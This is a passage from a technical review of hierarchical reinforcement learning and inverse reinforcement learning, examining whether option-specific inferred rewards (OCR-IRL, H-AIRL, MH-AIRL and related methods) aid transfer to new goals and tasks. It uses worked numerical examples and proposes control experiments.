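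How much the conditions rule out depends on how flexible the options are. If an option has separate parameters for every action in every state, and takes every action some of the time, the first condition forces all the actions in a state to have the same value, so the resulting reward can't be used to tell one action from another. If the option is almost deterministic, its gradient is close to zero whatever the values are, so nearly any reward satisfies the condition. OCR-IRL therefore needs options with fewer parameters than there are state-action pairs, and preferably some randomness.

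The next step turns each Q-feature into a reward for each option:

R_ω(s, a) = Q(s, ω, a) − Q̄(s, ω) + β_ω(s) A(s, ω)

where Q̄ is the average value of the option's actions. Suppose two actions are worth 6 and 4, and the option takes them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the average is 5.5. If letting the policy over options choose again is worth 5, then A is 0.5, and with a termination probability of 0.2 the last term is 0.1. The two actions get rewards of 0.6 and −1.4. This step is a form of shaping with an option-dependent potential, which can fail to cancel when the option changes, as explained earlier.

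A zero gradient can also mean the expert is at the worst point, or at a point that is best in one direction and worst in another. OCR-IRL therefore uses the second derivatives of the total reward. It discards features with mixed curvature, flips the sign of those that curve upwards, and gives the most weight to those that curve downwards most sharply. The trace, or sum of the curvatures, measures this sharpness. Suppose two features have traces of −3 and −4 for the option policies, and −40 and −30 for the termination functions. OCR-IRL scales each pair to length 1, giving (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), so the two features get equal weight. Without the scaling, the termination functions would largely determine the weights.

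OCR-IRL chooses the candidate reward with the sharpest peak at the expert's behaviour, meaning that small departures from that behaviour lower the return most. This is a sensible rule of thumb, and it avoids training an agent on each candidate. However, nothing guarantees that the chosen reward is the one the expert was maximising.

### The four-rooms test

Hwang and colleagues used the grid of four rooms, with the goal in the corner of the lower right room. Agents started in the upper left room, a third of their moves were replaced by random ones, and each step carried a penalty of 1 until they reached the goal. The researchers trained options on this task with an existing algorithm, option-critic, and used them to generate 50 demonstrations. They then moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room.

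The new agent had one policy and no options, so it couldn't use a separate reward for each option. Hwang and colleagues merged the rewards by averaging them with the old policy over options:

R_learned(s, a) = Σ_ω π_Ω(ω|s) R_ω(s, a)

They then mixed the result with the true reward of the new task:

R(s, a) = (1 − α) R_true(s, a) + α R_learned(s, a)

Over 20 repetitions, the agent learned fastest with α = 0.8. A reward from maximum-entropy IRL had no effect on learning in the new task. In the original task, the agent reached the optimal policy faster with the OCR-IRL reward alone than with the true reward.

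This is real reward transfer, since the new agent inherited neither a policy nor options. But the new goal was always in the same room as the old one, so the best route from the upper left room was much the same until the agent entered the last room. A reward for following the old route would help with most of the journey, even if it contained no information about sub-goals.

The agent also needed the true reward to find the new goal, and the weight of 0.8 doesn't mean that the learned reward contributed 80% of the result. Suppose the agent is in the last room, three steps from the new goal and three steps from the old corner in the opposite direction. Let the learned reward be 0 for heading to the corner or staying there, and −1 for each step the other way. With α = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, walking to the new goal gives a total reward of about −2.8, while waiting forever in the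 old corner gives −0.2 per step, or −20 in total, so the agent goes to the new goal. With α = 1, waiting in the corner gives a reward of 0, so the agent goes there and stays. In this example, the true reward determines where the agent ends up until α reaches about 0.97. The scale of the learned reward is also arbitrary, and doubling it would change the effect of a weight of 0.8.

The maximum-entropy baseline isn't a good test of whether the options mattered. It gave each cell its own reward, while OCR-IRL rewards particular actions, which guides a new agent much more directly. A closer comparison would apply the original method of Metelli and colleagues to the same recordings, with one policy in place of the options. If the resulting reward helped a new agent as much as OCR-IRL's did, the hierarchy would have added nothing.

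### Car on the Hill

Hwang and colleagues' other experiment tested whether OCR-IRL works with a noisy expert. A car with a weak engine has to build up speed in a valley before it can reach the top of a hill. The researchers wrote one option for each stage, recorded 20 demonstrations of each option, and replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. Over ten runs at each noise level, an agent trained on the OCR-IRL reward needed fewer rounds of training than one trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning got worse as the noise increased, and some of its cars never finished.

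Without noise, the OCR-IRL agent was optimal after one round of training. The training algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, normally starts by estimating only the immediate reward of each action, then looks one step further ahead in each later round. If it did so here, the learned reward already ranked the actions correctly before the agent did any planning. This makes training very fast, but it suggests that the reward largely encodes the expert's policy. The hill and the goal stayed the same, so the experiment did not test transfer.

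### Option-critic recovers without a learned reward

The algorithm that supplied the options in the four-rooms test can handle a moved goal by itself. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) derived the two gradients that OCR-IRL sets to zero and used them to improve the options under a known reward. The options need no sub-goals or rewards of their own. Each option's policy changes to increase the total reward for the whole task. An option becomes more likely to stop in states where it is worth less than the average over the available options, for example where continuing is worth 5 and choosing again is worth 8.

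In the four-rooms test of option-critic, the goal was in the east doorway for the first 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Across 350 runs, option-critic recovered from the move faster than an actor-critic agent and a SARSA agent, neither of which used options. All three had learned the first task at about the same rate, so faster learning in general doesn't explain option-critic's faster recovery. Its options also tended to end near doorways, although they weren't programmed to.

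Something useful evidently carried over, but it may not have been the options. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) compared option-critic's options before and after a goal change and found that the agent "completely relearns the options". An agent that relearns its options quickly can recover quickly without reusing the old ones. In some of these agents, a single option already controlled most of the behaviour before the goal moved, a problem discussed in a later section.

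In their own version, Chunduru and Precup give each option a mask that hides part of the observation, and reward the agent for keeping the masks different. After 30,000 episodes, they moved the goal or blocked a hallway, froze the lower layers of the network, and let the agent adjust the rest. Over ten runs, the masked options recovered faster than the ordinary ones and kept roughly their old behaviour. With a blocked hallway, ordinary option-critic failed in several runs. These agents had no inferred reward either, so the results suggest that a better set of options can improve transfer without one.

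*The Termination Critic* (2019) makes reuse easier to see because one set of options has to serve every goal. The goal switches between eight places in the four rooms every 20 episodes, and only the part of the agent that values the options is given its location. Options trained to end in predictable places were reusable, while those from a version of option-critic with a penalty for switching generalised poorly to unseen goals. Making options last longer isn't enough, since *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) found no evidence that longer-lasting options specialised in the same kind of grid. *Flexible Option Learning* (2021) moves the goal to another room after 500 episodes but makes the agent's moves more random at the same time, so its test mixes a new goal with new dynamics.

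### Options based on the agent's own senses

Konidaris and Barto, in *Building Portable Options*, proposed the agent space mentioned earlier, in which options use only features that keep their meaning across tasks. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012) developed the idea further in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*. Their example is a robot that searches two buildings for an object that gives off heat. The maps have nothing in common, but the temperature gauge helps the robot find the object in both buildings.

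Konidaris and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of transfer:

- Skills need only shared features. A skill such as "go through the door ahead" can be useful whatever the task rewards.
- Knowledge about values also needs tasks that are "reward-linked", meaning that the same feature determines the reward in each, such as a fixed reward for finding food.

Whether a moved goal is reward-linked depends on the features. If the agent can sense the goal's direction, walking towards the goal is equally valuable wherever the goal is, but if it senses only its own coordinates, the old values lead it to the goal's old corner. The OCR-IRL reward in the four-rooms test rewarded particular actions in particular cells and had no input for the goal's position, so it could help only where the old and new routes used the same actions.

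Konidaris and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer. In one set of experiments, the agent learned a function from shared features to values over a series of tasks, and used it for its initial value estimates in a new task. This has the same effect as reward shaping, so the function acts as a reward bonus learned from the agent's own experience instead of supplied by an expert. It substantially improved performance early in a new task, including in Keepaway, a simplified form of football. In the other experiments, the agent carried over options and performed almost as well as agents given perfect options for the new task. A fair comparison would need to test the two methods separately and together on the same tasks.

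### Successor features and the option keyboard

Successor features let an agent revalue an old policy as soon as the reward changes, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "carrying an object" or "standing on grass". For each old policy, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature. It then calculates the policy's value in a new task by multiplying each total by that feature's new weight and adding the results.

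Suppose policy A collects 4 units of the first feature and 1 of the second, while policy B collects 1 and 5. If the new weights are 1 and 0.5, A is worth 4.5 and B is worth 3.5. If they are −1 and 1, A is worth −3 and B is worth 4. The agent can calculate such values for every action in every state, and take the action with the highest value under any of its old policies. This procedure, called generalised policy improvement, produces a policy that is at least as good in the new task as each of the old ones, provided the estimates are exact.

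Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) extended the method to options in *The Option Keyboard*. They describe each option by a pseudo-reward that includes a bonus for stopping. The option stops when this bonus is larger than the most it could expect to collect by continuing. To combine options, the agent takes a weighted sum of their pseudo-rewards, with weights it chooses, then uses successor features to find a good policy without further training. For example, adding the pseudo-rewards for walking and grasping favours doing both at once, while subtracting the grasping pseudo-reward from the walking one favours walking without picking anything up. The combined option can take actions that neither original option would take. Barreto and colleagues demonstrated this on a resource management problem and a simulated four-legged robot.

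They also proved that every deterministic option corresponds to infinitely many pseudo-rewards. For a plain policy, one such reward is 0 for the action the policy would take and a negative number for any other. An agent trained on this reward will reproduce the policy exactly, even after the goal has moved. A reward that explains an option may therefore contain no more information than the option itself. The OCR-IRL reward resembles this construction, since it compares each action with the option's average. To be useful for transfer, a reward has to contain information about the option's purpose.

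Ordinary successor-feature methods use one fixed set of weights for the whole task (see the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In the option keyboard, a higher-level policy can choose new weights in each state, so the agent can first favour finding a key and then reaching the door. The agent still has to learn that policy from the new task's reward. The weights serve the same purpose as a sub-goal reward, but they don't have to be inferred from demonstrations.

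### Recent alternatives

Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, address a weakness of the successor representation, which records how often, with discounting, a policy is expected to visit each state. If the agent expects 0.5 discounted visits to a goal worth 10, its current state is worth 5. If the goal moves to a place with 0.2 expected visits, the agent can recalculate the value as 2 without any new learning. But these expected visits are for the old policy, which still heads for the old goal, and they change as the agent learns a better policy. Yu and Lengyel instead count visits under a policy that chooses among options as well as single moves. The route through the hallways changes less from goal to goal than the individual moves do, so the expected visits are more stable.

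The agents learned to reach one goal in the four rooms and then had to reach another. The shortest routes from the starting point to the two goals were 10 and 18 steps. Every agent could use single moves and the same eight options, none of which ended at either goal. The agents differed only in how they represented states. Over 20 runs, agents with the hierarchical representation adapted to the new goal more efficiently than those with the ordinary one (p = 0.008), and their representation changed less (p < 0.001). They also adapted more efficiently when the agents had to construct their own options (p = 0.026).

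In a separate comparison with ten runs, the hierarchical features did about as well as generalised policy improvement (p = 0.199), and combining the two did better than either alone. All the experiments used small grids with unchanged dynamics. The main test is still a good model for research on sub-goal rewards because it gives every agent the same options and varies only one other factor.

The options in that test are eigenoptions, whose rewards come from the layout of the environment. Each option rewards moves towards states that score higher on a pattern the agent extracts from random walks. Useful sub-goal rewards therefore don't have to come from an expert, at least in a four-room grid.

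*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* starts from demonstrations, as IRL does, but infers no reward. (It appeared in 2026 but reports research from 2018 to 2021.) It describes a state by the outcomes the agent can expect from different sequences of actions, such as "up, up, right reaches the goal". In an illustration with 660 tiny grid tasks, 2,544 states reduced to 370 distinct descriptions. Limiting the sequences to three steps reduced this to 217 but lost some distinctions that affect the best action.

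This makes skills easier to reuse because two tasks can contain the same sub-task even if they have no complete states in common. In one example, three grids share no complete states, but two contain the same vertical corridor, and a skill for going up it works in both. The paper reports that skills learned from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in unseen tasks. IRL methods could use the same demonstrations, so learning skills this way is the most direct alternative to learning a sub-goal reward. *Learning Reusable Options for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also learns options directly from demonstrations, using six optimal routes through a large four-room grid, and tests them on 24 new combinations of start and goal.

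Behavioural foundation models go further and learn policies for a whole family of rewards before seeing any task. The agent first explores without rewards and learns a policy that takes a task vector as an extra input. Each vector stands for a different weighting of the features. When a task arrives, the agent only has to find the right vector, which it usually infers from a prepared list of states and their rewards.

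In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) let the agent find the vector by trial and error. At each step, their algorithm picks a vector that looks promising or would lead to informative states, observes the reward, and updates its estimate by least squares. They tested it on ten random tasks with noisy rewards in a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. The agent could carry out the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 reward observations, not many more than the 81 entries in a list of every state's reward.

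All ten rewards were weighted sums of the model's features, and Bagot and colleagues note that the method can't proceed if the features don't encode the reward. This would matter for the goal change in the OCR-IRL experiment. One of their two feature sets records only which region of the grid the agent is in. If each room were one region, these features couldn't distinguish between two goal cells in the same room, so the reward would lead the agent to the right room but not to the right cell.

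### The missing control

The table shows what each main experiment varied. In all of them, the agent also received some information about the new task's reward.

| Study | What the agent carried over | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hwang and colleagues | A merged reward, without options | A learned reward against none, for an agent without options |
| Bacon and colleagues | The whole option-critic agent | An agent with options against agents without them |
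| Chunduru and Precup | The whole agent, with its lower layers frozen | Masked options against ordinary ones |
| Yu and Lengyel | State features and eight options | The features, with the options held constant |
| Bagot and colleagues | Policies for many possible rewards | How quickly the agent identifies the task, with no rival transfer method |

Only Hwang and colleagues' experiment measures what an inferred reward contributes, and only for an agent that couldn't use the options directly. To find out whether the reward adds anything to the options, someone would have to train four agents on the same moved goals:

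- one with the true reward only;
- one with the true reward and the learned reward;
- one with the true reward and the old options;
- one with the true reward, the learned reward and the old options.

The important comparison is between the last two agents. Suppose the first agent needs 100 episodes to reach the new goal reliably, the second needs 60, and the third and fourth both need 50. The learned reward would then help only an agent without options. Hwang and colleagues trained only the first two kinds of agent, so their result is compatible with this outcome.

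The options should stay frozen at first, so that the agent can't replace them as option-critic does. A second round could let each option retrain on its own unmerged reward. Sub-goal rewards are meant for this use, but the four-rooms test left it out. A bonus based on the old task's values, in the style of Konidaris and colleagues, would also be a useful comparison. If it did as well as the inferred reward, the agent would have gained from dense guidance about the old route, and inverse reinforcement learning would not have been necessary.

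The distance the goal moves also matters, because old options, an old policy and a reward for imitating that policy would be easier to tell apart if the goal moved to another room. If it stays in the same room, all three lead most of the way there. If it moves to the upper right room, the hallway options still work, but the imitation reward may favour the wrong hallway. A reward that captures the sub-goal of reaching a particular hallway would still be useful whenever the policy over options selects that hallway.

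The comparison should also include the preparation each method needs. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the benefits of a hierarchy have to outweigh the effort of discovering it. OCR-IRL uses only 50 demonstrations, but they came from options that an agent had already trained on the original task. Behavioural foundation models need a long period of exploration before the first task. An agent that will face a single new goal might do better to start from scratch, while one that will face hundreds can use the same preparation for all of them.

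## Can one set of options serve many tasks?

A robot that can open a microwave and move a kettle should need a new plan, but no new skills, to do the two jobs in a different order. Learning a shared set of options requires recordings of several tasks, which usually have no skill labels and often no task labels either. Several adversarial methods infer the missing labels while they train the policy. One of them, MH-AIRL, learned options that worked across a family of tasks and later sped up learning in new mazes, but it reused only the options' policies in the mazes, not the inferred reward. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test new combinations of sub-tasks, but they also reuse skills rather than inferred rewards.

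### Directed-Info GAIL: options the agent can recognise as it goes

InfoGAIL, an extension of GAIL, gives each demonstration a hidden code, which might stand for one demonstrator's style. It rewards the policy when a second network can recover the code from the whole trajectory. This reward doesn't work well if the code stands for an option and changes during the task, because the whole trajectory isn't available until the task ends.

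Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, therefore use directed information, which counts only what the past reveals:

I(τ → c) = H(c) − Σₜ H(cₜ | c₁…cₜ₋₁, τ₁…τₜ)

Here cₜ is the option at step t, τ₁…τₜ is the trajectory up to that point, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Directed information is high when the agent uses a variety of options and each one is easy to recognise from the behaviour so far.

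Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder uses the current state and the previous option to pick an option, and a decoder uses the state and that option to predict the expert's action. In the second, the encoder stays fixed while GAIL trains the options' policies.

In one experiment, the expert drew a circle clockwise and then retraced it anticlockwise, so each point on the circle had two correct actions. The method found one option for each direction. The researchers then replaced the policy over options by hand, and the agent drew the circles in the opposite order. This is an early example of recombining learned options, although the researchers supplied the new order. The division into options depended on an extra penalty for switching between them. Without it, the method split the circles into semicircles, which also fit the recordings.

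Finding the right sub-tasks doesn't guarantee working options. With 500 demonstrations of a robot arm moving an object, the method correctly separated picking from placing, but the arm still failed to grasp the object. The arm did much better after Sharma and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the expert's actions.

### Option-GAIL: matching the options as well as the actions

The two levels of a hierarchical policy depend on each other, so training them separately can give a poor result. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021) train both together in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*. The discriminator in their method, Option-GAIL, takes the current and previous options as input, along with the state and action that GAIL's discriminator uses.

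Suppose an expert turns left at a junction half the time. A single option that turns at random would produce the same behaviour as two options, one for each direction, with a policy over options that picks between them at random. These two hierarchical policies have the same state-action frequencies, but they differ in how often each option occurs with each state and action. Jing and colleagues proved that each possible set of frequencies that include the options belongs to exactly one hierarchical policy.

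The recordings don't show the expert's options, so Option-GAIL uses a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first finds the most likely sequence of options for each recording under the current policy. The second trains the discriminator and both levels of the policy as if those labels were correct. To find the sequence, the method keeps a running score for each option:

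score(oₜ) = max over oₜ₋₁ of [score(oₜ₋₁) + log π_H(oₜ|sₜ, oₜ₋₁) + log π_L(aₜ|sₜ, oₜ)]

π_H is the policy over options and π_L is the policy inside an option. Suppose three recorded actions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 under option A, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under option B. If we labelled each action separately, we would get A, B, A. But if the policy keeps the same option with probability 0.9 at each step, the sequence A, A, A has a probability proportional to 0.256 × 0.81 = 0.207, compared with 0.384 × 0.01 = 0.004 for A, B, A. The method therefore treats the middle action as an unusual one for option A.

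The uniqueness proof takes the option labels as given. In practice they come from the learner's own policy, so a different start to training could lead to different options that fit the recordings equally well.

### H-AIRL: a reward for choosing options

Option-GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, replace GAIL with AIRL to get one. Their method, H-AIRL, uses one-step options. It treats the previous option z as part of the state, and the choice of the next option z′ as part of the action:

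extended state = (s, z), extended action = (z′, a)

AIRL then works as usual. It learns a reward R(s, z, z′, a), and the policy trains on

R(s, z, z′, a) − log π_H(z′|s, z) − log π_L(a|s, z′)

The reward therefore scores the switch between options as well as the action. If the agent has to push a box aside, for example, the reward could be higher for switching from pushing to walking once the way is clear.

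This makes it different from a set of separate sub-goal rewards, and possibly harder to reuse. If the learned reward favours pushing before walking, it may penalise correct behaviour in a new task that needs the opposite order. The reward is also fitted to option choices that the learner labelled itself because nobody observed them, so dividing the same recordings in two ways could lead to two different rewards.

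H-AIRL also adds a directed-information bonus for each choice of option:

log [P(z′ | behaviour so far) / π_H(z′|s, z)]

P is a recogniser's estimate of which option is running. Suppose the policy picks among four options with equal probability, and the recogniser gives the right one a probability of 0.75. The bonus is log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. If the policy always runs the same option, both probabilities are 1 and the bonus is 0. Directed-Info GAIL leaves out the π_H term, which does little harm there because the encoder is fixed before the options train. When both levels train together, leaving it out would be a mistake, because using four options would score log 0.75 ≈ −0.29, which is lower than the score of 0 for always running one.

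The bonus helped in the experiments. When a four-legged robot had to push a box aside and enter a room, H-AIRL scored 113.9 with the bonus and 81.6 without it, compared with the expert's 116.0. On the hopper, removing the bonus reduced the score from 3,502 to 1,841. The difference on a two-legged walker was smaller than the variation between the three runs. Chen and colleagues also found that Directed-Info GAIL did worse than ordinary GAIL and attributed this to its two-stage training, whereas Sharma and colleagues had reported similar scores for the two methods. In all these tests the agent trained and performed on the same task, so the results do not show whether the options or the reward can be shared across tasks.

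### MH-AIRL: one code for the task and one for the option

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) extends H-AIRL to a family of tasks. Its method, MH-AIRL, uses a task code C that stays the same for a whole episode and an option code z that can change at every step. Both levels of the policy receive the task code, so they become π_H(z′|s, z, C) and π_L(a|s, z′, C). The researchers choose the distribution of task codes in advance.

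The policy's training signal adds two information terms to the imitation reward from AIRL:

α₁ log P(C | whole trajectory) + α₂ Σ log [P(z′ | past, C) / π_H(z′|s, z, C)] + α₃ Σ (imitation reward)

The first term comes from the mutual information between the task code and the trajectory, and rewards the agent for behaving in ways that let a recogniser identify its task code. The recogniser can use the whole trajectory because the task code never changes. The second term is H-AIRL's directed-information bonus, now computed within each task. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ set the balance between the terms.

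Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw task codes at random and run the current policy with them.
2. Train the two recognisers on these runs, for which the agent knows its own task and option codes.
3. Use the recognisers to infer task and option codes for the expert's recordings.
4. Train the discriminator to separate the labelled recordings from the agent's runs.
5. Train both levels of the policy on the three-part signal.

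The recognisers learn only from the agent's behaviour, so their early labels for the expert are probably little better than guesses. The labels should improve as the agent's behaviour becomes more like the expert's. The system has five networks, and the researchers had to tune how often to update each one. They describe this complexity as the method's main limitation, although the same settings worked on all their tasks.

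It's unclear how the agent learns which code stands for which task. If the recordings contain no task labels, swapping two codes everywhere would often leave the training signal unchanged. An agent could then learn every task and still do the wrong one when given a code at test time. In one benchmark, the robot's mass depends on the code, which would help the agent match codes to tasks. In the others, the agent must learn the match some other way. Chen and colleagues write that the robots' states include the task code, so the recorded states may have included it too.

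### Four families of tasks

The benchmarks vary different things from task to task:

- In HalfCheetah-MultiVel, a two-legged runner has to reach half of a target speed, stop, and then reach the full target speed. The target varies.
- In Walker-RandParam, a walking robot has to reach speeds of 2, 0 and 4 in turn. Its mass varies.
- In Ant-MultiGoal, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal by way of a corner. The goal varies.
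- In Kitchen-MultiSeq, a robot arm has to complete four of seven sub-tasks in order, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. There are 24 different sequences.

People provided the Kitchen demonstrations, and trained agents provided the rest. Two of the comparison methods are versions of MH-AIRL. MH-GAIL replaces AIRL with GAIL, and H-AIRL removes the task code. The table gives average returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

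| Benchmark | Expert | MH-AIRL | MH-GAIL | H-AIRL | Option-GAIL | Directed-Info GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah-MultiVel | 376.6 | 292.8 ± 16.0 | 211.3 ± 52.7 | 126.9 ± 21.9 | −44.9 ± 52.0 | 56.8 ± 49.8 |
| Walker-RandParam | 400.0 | 357.6 ± 12.1 | 268.9 ± 49.3 | 225.5 ± 12.9 | 132.0 ± 54.8 | 225.2 ± 14.0 |
| Ant-MultiGoal | 1,593.2 | 1,530.8 ± 15.2 | 1,064.8 ± 180.3 | 533.8 ± 40.7 | 383.1 ± 13.5 | 328.1 ± 19.9 |
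| Kitchen-MultiSeq | 400.0 | 352.6 ± 15.1 | 212.1 ± 25.3 | 84.0 ± 11.0 | 204.7 ± 56.4 | 131.8 ± 53.3 |

MH-AIRL did best on every benchmark. Its lead over three multi-task imitation methods without options was larger on the ant and kitchen tasks than on the other two. This suggests that a hierarchy is most useful when tasks are long and have clear stages.

### What the drop without a task code means

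On Kitchen, removing the task code reduced the return from 352.6 to 84.0. After the arm has opened the microwave, the right next step might be the kettle in one task and a burner in another, and the agent can't tell which from the state of the kitchen. Even a perfect set of shared options would therefore be of little use without a policy over options that takes the task as an input.

The drop is weaker evidence about whether the options themselves are shared. The policies inside MH-AIRL's options also receive the task code, so a single option could open the microwave in one task and turn on a burner in another. H-AIRL removes the code from both levels and from the discriminator. A better test would remove the code only from the options and keep it in the policy over options. If performance did not drop, the same options would be serving every task.

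Chen and colleagues ran this test on the walker, and performance dropped. They explain that a heavier body needs different movements, so the options have to adapt to the task. For changes of goal or speed, they argue that the same options can serve every task, and their plots support this. Across six target speeds, the runner used one option to speed up and another to slow down. But the options still received the task code as input, so the plots don't show that the options would work without it.

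The size of the Kitchen drop also depends on the imitation method. Option-GAIL scored 204.7 without a task code, almost as much as MH-GAIL's 212.1 with one. The code therefore made a large difference with AIRL but apparently little with GAIL, and part of the 269-point drop may come from H-AIRL's poor performance on mixed demonstrations. Option-GAIL's score is also surprisingly high for an agent that has no information about which sequence to follow. Perhaps many of the sequences overlap, or the score doesn't depend strictly on the order.

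According to the paper, the test tasks were not in the demonstrations. This is plausible for goals, speeds and masses, since a new value can lie between old ones. However, the paper does not describe a held-out set of kitchen sequences, and its encoding makes such a test difficult. Each sequence is a list of 24 numbers with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so the code for an unseen sequence would not indicate which sub-tasks it involves or their order.

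### Reusing the options in new mazes

Chen and colleagues also tested whether options could be reused outside the original family of tasks. They trained MH-AIRL in PointCell, an open area where the expert moved only horizontally or vertically to reach 100 different goals. The method found four options, one for each direction. They then moved the agent to two new layouts, PointRoom and PointMaze, each with four difficult goals. The agent received no demonstrations there, and its only reward was for reaching the goal.

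The lower level of the new policy started with the old options' weights, and training continued from there. The agent learned much faster than baselines including ordinary PPO and DAC, an option-learning method, even though the baselines trained for more episodes.

This is policy transfer applied to the lower level of the hierarchy. The new agent trained on the true reward of the new task, so the result provides no evidence about the reward MH-AIRL inferred. The old options were only a starting point and may have changed during training. They would have helped mainly with exploration. An agent that can already travel in four directions is much more likely to come across a distant goal in a maze than an untrained agent, which moves at random and tends to stay near the start.

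The paper does propose a reward for reuse under new dynamics. It applies AIRL's split between reward and potential to the extended state:

f = g(s, z|C) + γh(s′, z′|C) − h(s, z|C)

The potential h depends on the option, but the steps before and after a switch use the same value of h, so this form avoids the leftover shaping described earlier. The paper adapts AIRL's proof by replacing the state with the extended state. None of its experiments trains a new agent on g.

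### Sharing parts of the reward

Tasks can also share parts of their rewards, with no options at all. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study many agents who act in the same environment but want different things, such as commuters who care about speed, cost and crowding to different degrees. They model each agent's preferences among actions as a weighted mixture of k basic patterns:

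θᵢ(s, a) = wᵢ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(s, a)

With 128 agents, 100 states and five actions, one of which serves as a reference, each agent's separate model would need 100 × 4 = 400 numbers, or 51,200 in total. With eight shared patterns, 8 × 400 + 128 × 8 = 4,224 numbers are enough. The method converts each pattern into a reward once, then mixes the results for each agent. An agent who never uses one train line can still get a reward estimate for it if enough other agents with related tastes use it.

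Tran and colleagues test reward transfer, which the MH-AIRL maze test does not. They compute new policies from the learned rewards after the environment changes, and report smaller losses than with the baselines. With 128 tasks, their method was up to 13 times faster than one that handles each task separately.

However, the method relies on the strong assumption that the average reward over actions in each state, under some fixed weighting, is already known. It uses this average to remove the usual ambiguity in the reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, as AIRL assumes, that average is the reward itself, so there is nothing left to learn. The method is therefore better suited to rewards that depend on actions. Setting the k weights for a new task also requires some demonstrations of that task.

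*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) divides the reward differently, learning a "common sense" part from several tasks and adding it to each task's own reward. It also compares agents trained while the reward is being learned with agents trained from scratch on the finished reward, a check that MH-AIRL's reward still needs.

Other recent work makes the hierarchy easier to learn by providing part of it in advance. *SPLASH!* (2025) starts with ready-made options, so it doesn't have to discover them. People demonstrate a task by choosing among these options, and the method learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025), the learner receives a list of possible sub-tasks, and sometimes a few labelled recordings, and works out which sub-task each team member was doing.

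### New combinations of sub-tasks

Several recent robot studies leave out certain combinations of sub-tasks during training and test them afterwards. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) does this in a simulated kitchen with the same kinds of sub-tasks as MH-AIRL's. It holds out three sequences, leaving 509 of the 566 human demonstrations for training. Every individual sub-task still appears in the training data, but no training sequence begins with the same two sub-tasks as the hardest held-out sequence. Unlike MH-AIRL's 24 kitchen codes, the written instructions used by this method can describe a new sequence in familiar words.

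In *UniSkill* (2025), a robot watches a video of a task and extracts a representation of each skill. It succeeded in 42% of trials when the video combined four tasks that the robot had not seen together in policy training, and in 72% of trials with one combination of three. With videos of people, it succeeded in 33% of trials on combinations of two. The video shows the correct order, so these trials test whether the robot can carry out a new sequence, not whether it can plan one.

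*Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) is closer to option discovery. Its method, BUDS, finds skills in demonstrations of several tasks, and one experiment tests whether these skills can solve variants that need different combinations of sub-tasks. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) instead divides every task into the same two phases, lining up with an object and then interacting with it. The robot learned 1,000 tasks from less than 24 hours of demonstrations and could handle new objects of a familiar kind, but handling new objects is a different sort of generalisation from reordering old sub-tasks.

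Other studies change which object goes where. *SkillMemo* (2026) trains a robot to put a strawberry in a bowl and a lemon on a plate, then tests it on putting the strawberry on the plate. Adding a memory of skills raised the success rate from 65% to 75%. The baseline reached 65% without that memory, so much of this ability evidently doesn't need an explicit set of skills.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) uses four coloured cubes and four plates in the same colours. The demonstrations cover only the four matching pairs, leaving 12 combinations to test. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, the baseline put it on the blue plate, as in the demonstrations. It had learned to pick up each cube and to reach each plate, but not to choose the plate independently of the cube. A method that aligns the skills across tasks placed the cube correctly and did better overall on the unseen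 combinations.

Tasks with new structures may be harder still. The benchmark *MESA* (2026) includes 12 unseen tasks with a familiar structure and eight with an unfamiliar one. Four of the eight require the robot to move two objects after training only on tasks with one object. The other four require it to open something, put an object inside and close it again, but each training task involved only opening or only closing.

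These studies show that learned skills can sometimes be recombined, but they do not test whether an inferred reward for each skill would help. It might, because an option used in a new order often has to start where a different option has just finished. The arm may be in an unfamiliar position, or an open door may be in the way. With a sub-goal reward, the agent could practise the option until it succeeded from the new starting point.

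The kitchen with held-out sequences would be a good place to run a comparison like the one suggested earlier for moved goals. All agents could start with the same old options and the same description of the new sequence. Some would then retrain those options on their inferred rewards, and others on the true reward alone.

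## Can language models supply the sub-goal rewards?

Inferring a sub-goal reward from demonstrations requires expert recordings and a way to segment them, neither of which is strictly necessary with a language model. A person describes the sub-goal in words, and the model either judges which situations fit the description or writes a program that checks for success. The main example, MaestroMotif, trained five options this way for the video game NetHack, then combined them to do new tasks without further training. This is good evidence that the options can be reused, but weaker evidence about the rewards, because the agent no longer used them once training ended.

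### Motif: fitting a reward to a model's preferences

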